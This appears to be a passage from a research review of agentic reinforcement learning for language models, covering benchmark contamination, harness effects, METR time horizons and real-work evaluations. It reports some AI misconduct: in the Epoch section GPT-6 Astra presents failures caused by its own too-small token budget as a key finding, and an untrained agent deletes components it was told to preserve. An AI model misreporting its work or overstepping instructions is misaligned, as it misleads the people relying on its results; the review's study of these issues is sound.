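- It tested too narrowly. Asked to support default values in both named and unnamed functions, it handled the unnamed form and wrote tests only for that form.
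- It broke something that worked. Asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components that the instruction had said to preserve.
- It checked its work against its own assumption. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then tested its solver on one-dimensional data.

The trained model avoided these mistakes on the same tasks. For the physics problem, it chose a known two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that produces it, and used the pair as an independent check, which exposed an instability in its solver.

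Mehta and colleagues connect each change to a property of their training tasks, such as hidden graders and the lack of a reference solution. They acknowledge that those two properties are common in coding environments. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, had already been through RL on agentic tasks, so hidden graders alone would probably have produced the changes already. The detailed requirements and the penalty for breaking existing behaviour are more plausible causes, but the researchers didn't train a model without them.

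Ritchie and colleagues did a similar analysis for the model trained on office work. They examined 103 pairs, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro, and described four changes: the trained model set better immediate goals, kept better track of what it had found, held on to the original requirements during repairs, and checked the result that mattered. In a library task, the untrained model extracted 44 books, reread its own file and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the source and found 347 authors in each before it continued.

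They also measured conduct on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whether or not the model solved them.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs that edited files again after a test passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Information retrieved that the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

These measures avoid the main weakness of the paired readings, which is that the researchers chose tasks because the trained model had succeeded on them. Any comparison of a failure with a success will make the successful agent look more careful. The informative control would be the tasks that only the untrained model solved. The trained model solved about 42 more SWE-Bench Pro tasks in total, so if 77 were new successes, there are about 35 such tasks. That estimate is rough because the published counts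 don't fully agree. For the 40 held-out office tasks, the study lists 12 new successes, but the scored run contains only 11 successes in total. If the trained model dropped requirements and tested narrowly on the tasks it lost, the four categories describe failure in general and are little evidence of what training changed.

In both studies, the researchers based their categories on the same attempts they described. In the office study, Claude Opus 4.8 traced each failure to its cause, and the researchers checked its reports against the raw records before using them as examples. Neither study had a reader label the attempts without knowing which model produced them.

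Across all 731 tasks, about 260 more runs included a formal test but only 42 more tasks were solved, so most of the additional testing did not turn a failure into a success. The effort floor, which rewarded using tools and finishing, could also explain part of the change in how the model worked. In an earlier evaluation for their companion study, Mehta and colleagues saw the score on Toolathlon's Office category rise from 0% to 16.5%, which could mean only that the model had started to finish those tasks. The Finance score rose from 25.0% to 35.1%, which is harder to explain by effort alone.

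### Evidence for memorized conventions

Other work finds that agents also learn the format of their training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that RL in a single fixed harness often teaches a model to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. When the way of calling tools changes, the model writes more commands that the harness can't read. For this reason, the developers train their coding model in several harnesses.

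*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in one harness, ZeroClaw, and also tested it in two others, OpenClaw and Codex. Its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.0% in ZeroClaw, from 11.4% to 14.7% in OpenClaw and from 12.2% to 16.8% in Codex. In percentage points, the gains in OpenClaw and Codex were only a quarter to a third of the gain in ZeroClaw. Relative to the starting scores, they were 29% and 38%, much closer to ZeroClaw's 42%. The untrained model was already almost three times as accurate in ZeroClaw, so the difference in points partly reflects how hard the other two harnesses were for it. The model learned both general working habits and harness-specific ones, since it checked its own work more and moved from general shell commands to the harness's dedicated tools.

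Tool descriptions matter as well as harnesses. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) trained models on altered versions of tool definitions. Fine-tuning on demonstrations added 14.6 points on the kinds of change in the training data and 8.8 on new combinations of them, but it lowered scores by 2.4 points on a kind of change the model had never seen. RL on a mixture of seven variants raised scores on four real benchmarks by 3.0 points for the variants in training and 0.3 for the others, which is close to what we would expect if the model had only become familiar with the training variants.

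*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that RL made agents flexible in small ways. They dropped a memorized sequence of calls when a single combined tool could replace it, and they followed updated calculation rules better than agents that had only imitated demonstrations. But when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run and stated the new order in the documentation, both kinds of agent did far worse and often kept to the old order. An agent that had learned to read the documentation and act on it should have handled the change.

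A model can learn general habits and local conventions in the same run, so these results don't refute the habit account. But they do mean that gains measured in the training harness, including those in the category experiment, probably reflect both. The gains in unfamiliar harnesses in Surge's coding study are harder to attribute to conventions. My best reading of the evidence is that RL on a capable model mostly improves how it works over many turns, but that part of any gain comes from learning the format, and that this part is larger when the training is narrow.

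### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same reward, excluding tasks from some fields. One copy would always use the same harness, while the other would get different tool names, command formats and turn limits between groups of attempts. Researchers would then test both copies and the untrained model in a familiar and an unfamiliar harness, on included and excluded fields, with about 100 attempts per task. If the first copy loses its lead over the untrained model in the unfamiliar harness and the second keeps it, the difference between their leads is the part of the improvement due to conventions. If the untrained model catches up when given many attempts, training mostly improved reliability.

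To separate habits from skills, the experiment needs one more condition, in which the harness imposes the habits on the untrained model. The harness could make the model list the task's requirements before its first edit, test each one before submitting, and try a new approach after repeating a command. If the untrained model then recovers most of the gain, it already had the skills. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because a model can follow a checklist badly. For the paired readings, people who don't know which model produced each attempt should label a random sample that includes tasks the trained model no longer solves.

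The test would take 60,000 attempts (three models, two harnesses, 100 tasks and 100 attempts per task), more than half the number in DeepSWE-Preview's whole training run. With 32 attempts per task it would take about 19,000, but it could then miss a crossing as late as some of those that Yue and colleagues found.

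## Benchmark gains and real work

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it eighteen months later. Like many other benchmarks, it uses hidden tests for grading. Clients who pay for software and researchers who delegate experiments care about more than these tests measure, so higher scores may not mean a proportional increase in useful work.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

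OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is the faulty graders mentioned earlier. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six engineers reviewed each task that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of those tasks.

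In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue was a request for the Python tool pylint to read type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features missing from the instruction. For example, the developers of the maths library sympy fixed three issues in one pull request, and the task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. If no agent could legitimately solve any of the 82, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

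The second reason is that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise in the best score. Memorization could therefore explain the rise, though it may not, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

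OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the developers' fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identifier.

This kind of contamination distorts a comparison of one model before and after RL less than a comparison of successive models. Pretraining exposed the model to the fix before either measurement, although RL could still teach it to make better use of what it memorized. When successive models are compared, each new one's training data may contain more about the benchmark.

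OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases and no complete copy of a fix. Benchmarks also become less useful when models solve nearly every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so neither benchmark can measure much further improvement.

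### Judging the finished work

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

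The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) moves further from software tests by giving agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. About 46% of the failures were complete enough to judge but below professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed. Anthropic's November 2026 table lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a score near 40% has a standard error of about three points, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

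Of all the measures here, this index is the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond tasks with automatic tests, but it is weaker evidence about everyday use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is better on long, difficult or complex tasks. The index contains many projects of that kind, so a model can double its score without most users noticing.

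### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes ability by the length of task a model can do. It times skilled people on each task, or estimates how long they would take, and then fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped function, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in much less than 27 hours.

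The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the recorded times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon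 could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis could not check for.

Multiplying task length by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the time horizon can double at a steady rate while the models' rate of improvement changes a lot.

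METR's update also includes tasks that no program can grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none useful. However, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on METR's scale, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) notes that there are few tasks that programs can't grade, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

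### Work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. Staff grade each result by hand, using a rubric based on what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could delegate the task to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met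 the employee standard on any task.

A model can average 82% on rubrics without finishing any task. If a task has ten rubric items and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per item, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Usefulness can therefore stay near zero while rubric scores climb, then rise quickly. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one in one try most of the time, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it.

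*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranks the leading models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on its 206 tasks from 11 specialist fields, but did poorly at software engineering. When careful tests of realistic work put different models first, a lead of a few points on a coding benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be more useful in a particular job.

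*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. The researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the doubling understates the gain if they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

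A simple calculation connects such figures to time saved. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, checking its result takes $c$ hours, and the person redoes the whole task after a failure. Delegating then costs the person $c + (1-p)T$ hours, which is less than $T$ only if

$$c < pT.$$

On a three-hour task, an agent saves time only if checking its work takes less than 41 minutes at 23% success, or less than 83 minutes at 46%. Running a test suite takes far less. Checking a research plan, or noticing that a surprising finding comes from a bad token budget, can take as long as the work itself. At the same success rate, an agent therefore saves less time on work that is hard to check.

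### How much to credit to agentic training

Controlled runs on open models show that agentic training can add tens of points on tasks like those in training and usually adds a few points on other tasks. These runs can't show how much of the progress from GPT-5 to GPT-6 came from agentic training, because companies change many things at once. *GPT-6 Astra* credits bets across "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without a breakdown. OpenAI updated its harness, Codex, in the same launch, and the announcement credits the new model and harness together with finishing browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast.

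Independent testers change their harnesses too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade to the test harness in February 2026, so differences between scores from before and after that date partly reflect the upgrade.

Even complete data might not give a single answer, because the effect of each ingredient depends on the others. Suppose an old model scores 20%. Better pretraining alone would raise its score to 30%, agentic training alone to 40%, and both together to 70%. Agentic training then accounts for 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted last. Cursor's report on Composer 2 found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL, which suggests that real models behave somewhat like this. To measure this effect, a company would have to run the same agentic training on its old and new base models and test all four versions in one harness.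 Companies may well have such results, but they rarely publish them.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and maths, where programs can check answers and RL is easy to apply. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, although that series has too little early data for a firm comparison. This pattern is indirect evidence that RL caused much of the speed-up, but companies also concentrated other efforts on programming and maths.

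More RL did not bring sudden leaps, though. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that greatly scaling up RL might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. It didn't, although the time horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so the speed-up has continued, but on a changed set of tasks.

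AI now also helps build the next AI. METR spent part of 2026 studying this inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If so, agentic training contributes both by making a model a better agent and by making it a better assistant for whoever trains its successor. Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

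The size of recent gains is also hard to explain from the published experiments. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 20 points on the Remote Labor Index, whereas Surge AI's coding run, one of the best controlled tests of transfer, gained 7 points across its outside benchmarks. Either agentic training at the largest companies works far better than anything published, or other ingredients produced much of the gain. The public evidence doesn't show which.

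### Whether open-ended work is catching up

RL needs a grader, and graders are easiest to build for tasks where a program can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. On this view, agentic training mostly improves performance on verifiable tasks, and benchmark scores overstate progress on open-ended tasks by more each year.

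Alternatively, gains on open-ended work may follow benchmark gains with a delay. The year's rise on the Remote Labor Index, the doubling at OpenAI and the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" on METR's evaluation-design task all fit this. So does the finding that a rubric written and scored by a language model can train an agent about as well as unit tests, since RL is then not limited to tasks with tests.

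The two accounts imply different trends in the ratio of benchmark to real-work time horizons. The ratio stays constant if real work lags by a fixed delay and both horizons double at the same rate, and it grows if the gap is widening. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time and found that extrapolations from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ratio of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 18 months.

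The ratio is smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, and METR's 27-hour horizon is about 7 to 13 times as long, a delay of 10 to 13 months. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes, so they still fail a fifth of tasks that short. Those failures probably have little to do with length. A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, while a colleague's request may depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

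Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. Part of that increase must come from the forecasts Naam used, which rise faster than METR's measurements. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, horizons lengthen about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap would not have tripled even if OpenAI's horizon had not changed.

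The evidence for a widening gap is a few months of data and some extrapolated forecasts. The case for a delay relies on several measures that have each improved but were never designed for comparison with METR's. There is better evidence against a strong version of the widening-gap view, because models have clearly improved at open-ended work over the past year. It is still unclear whether they are improving as fast at open-ended work as at checkable work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
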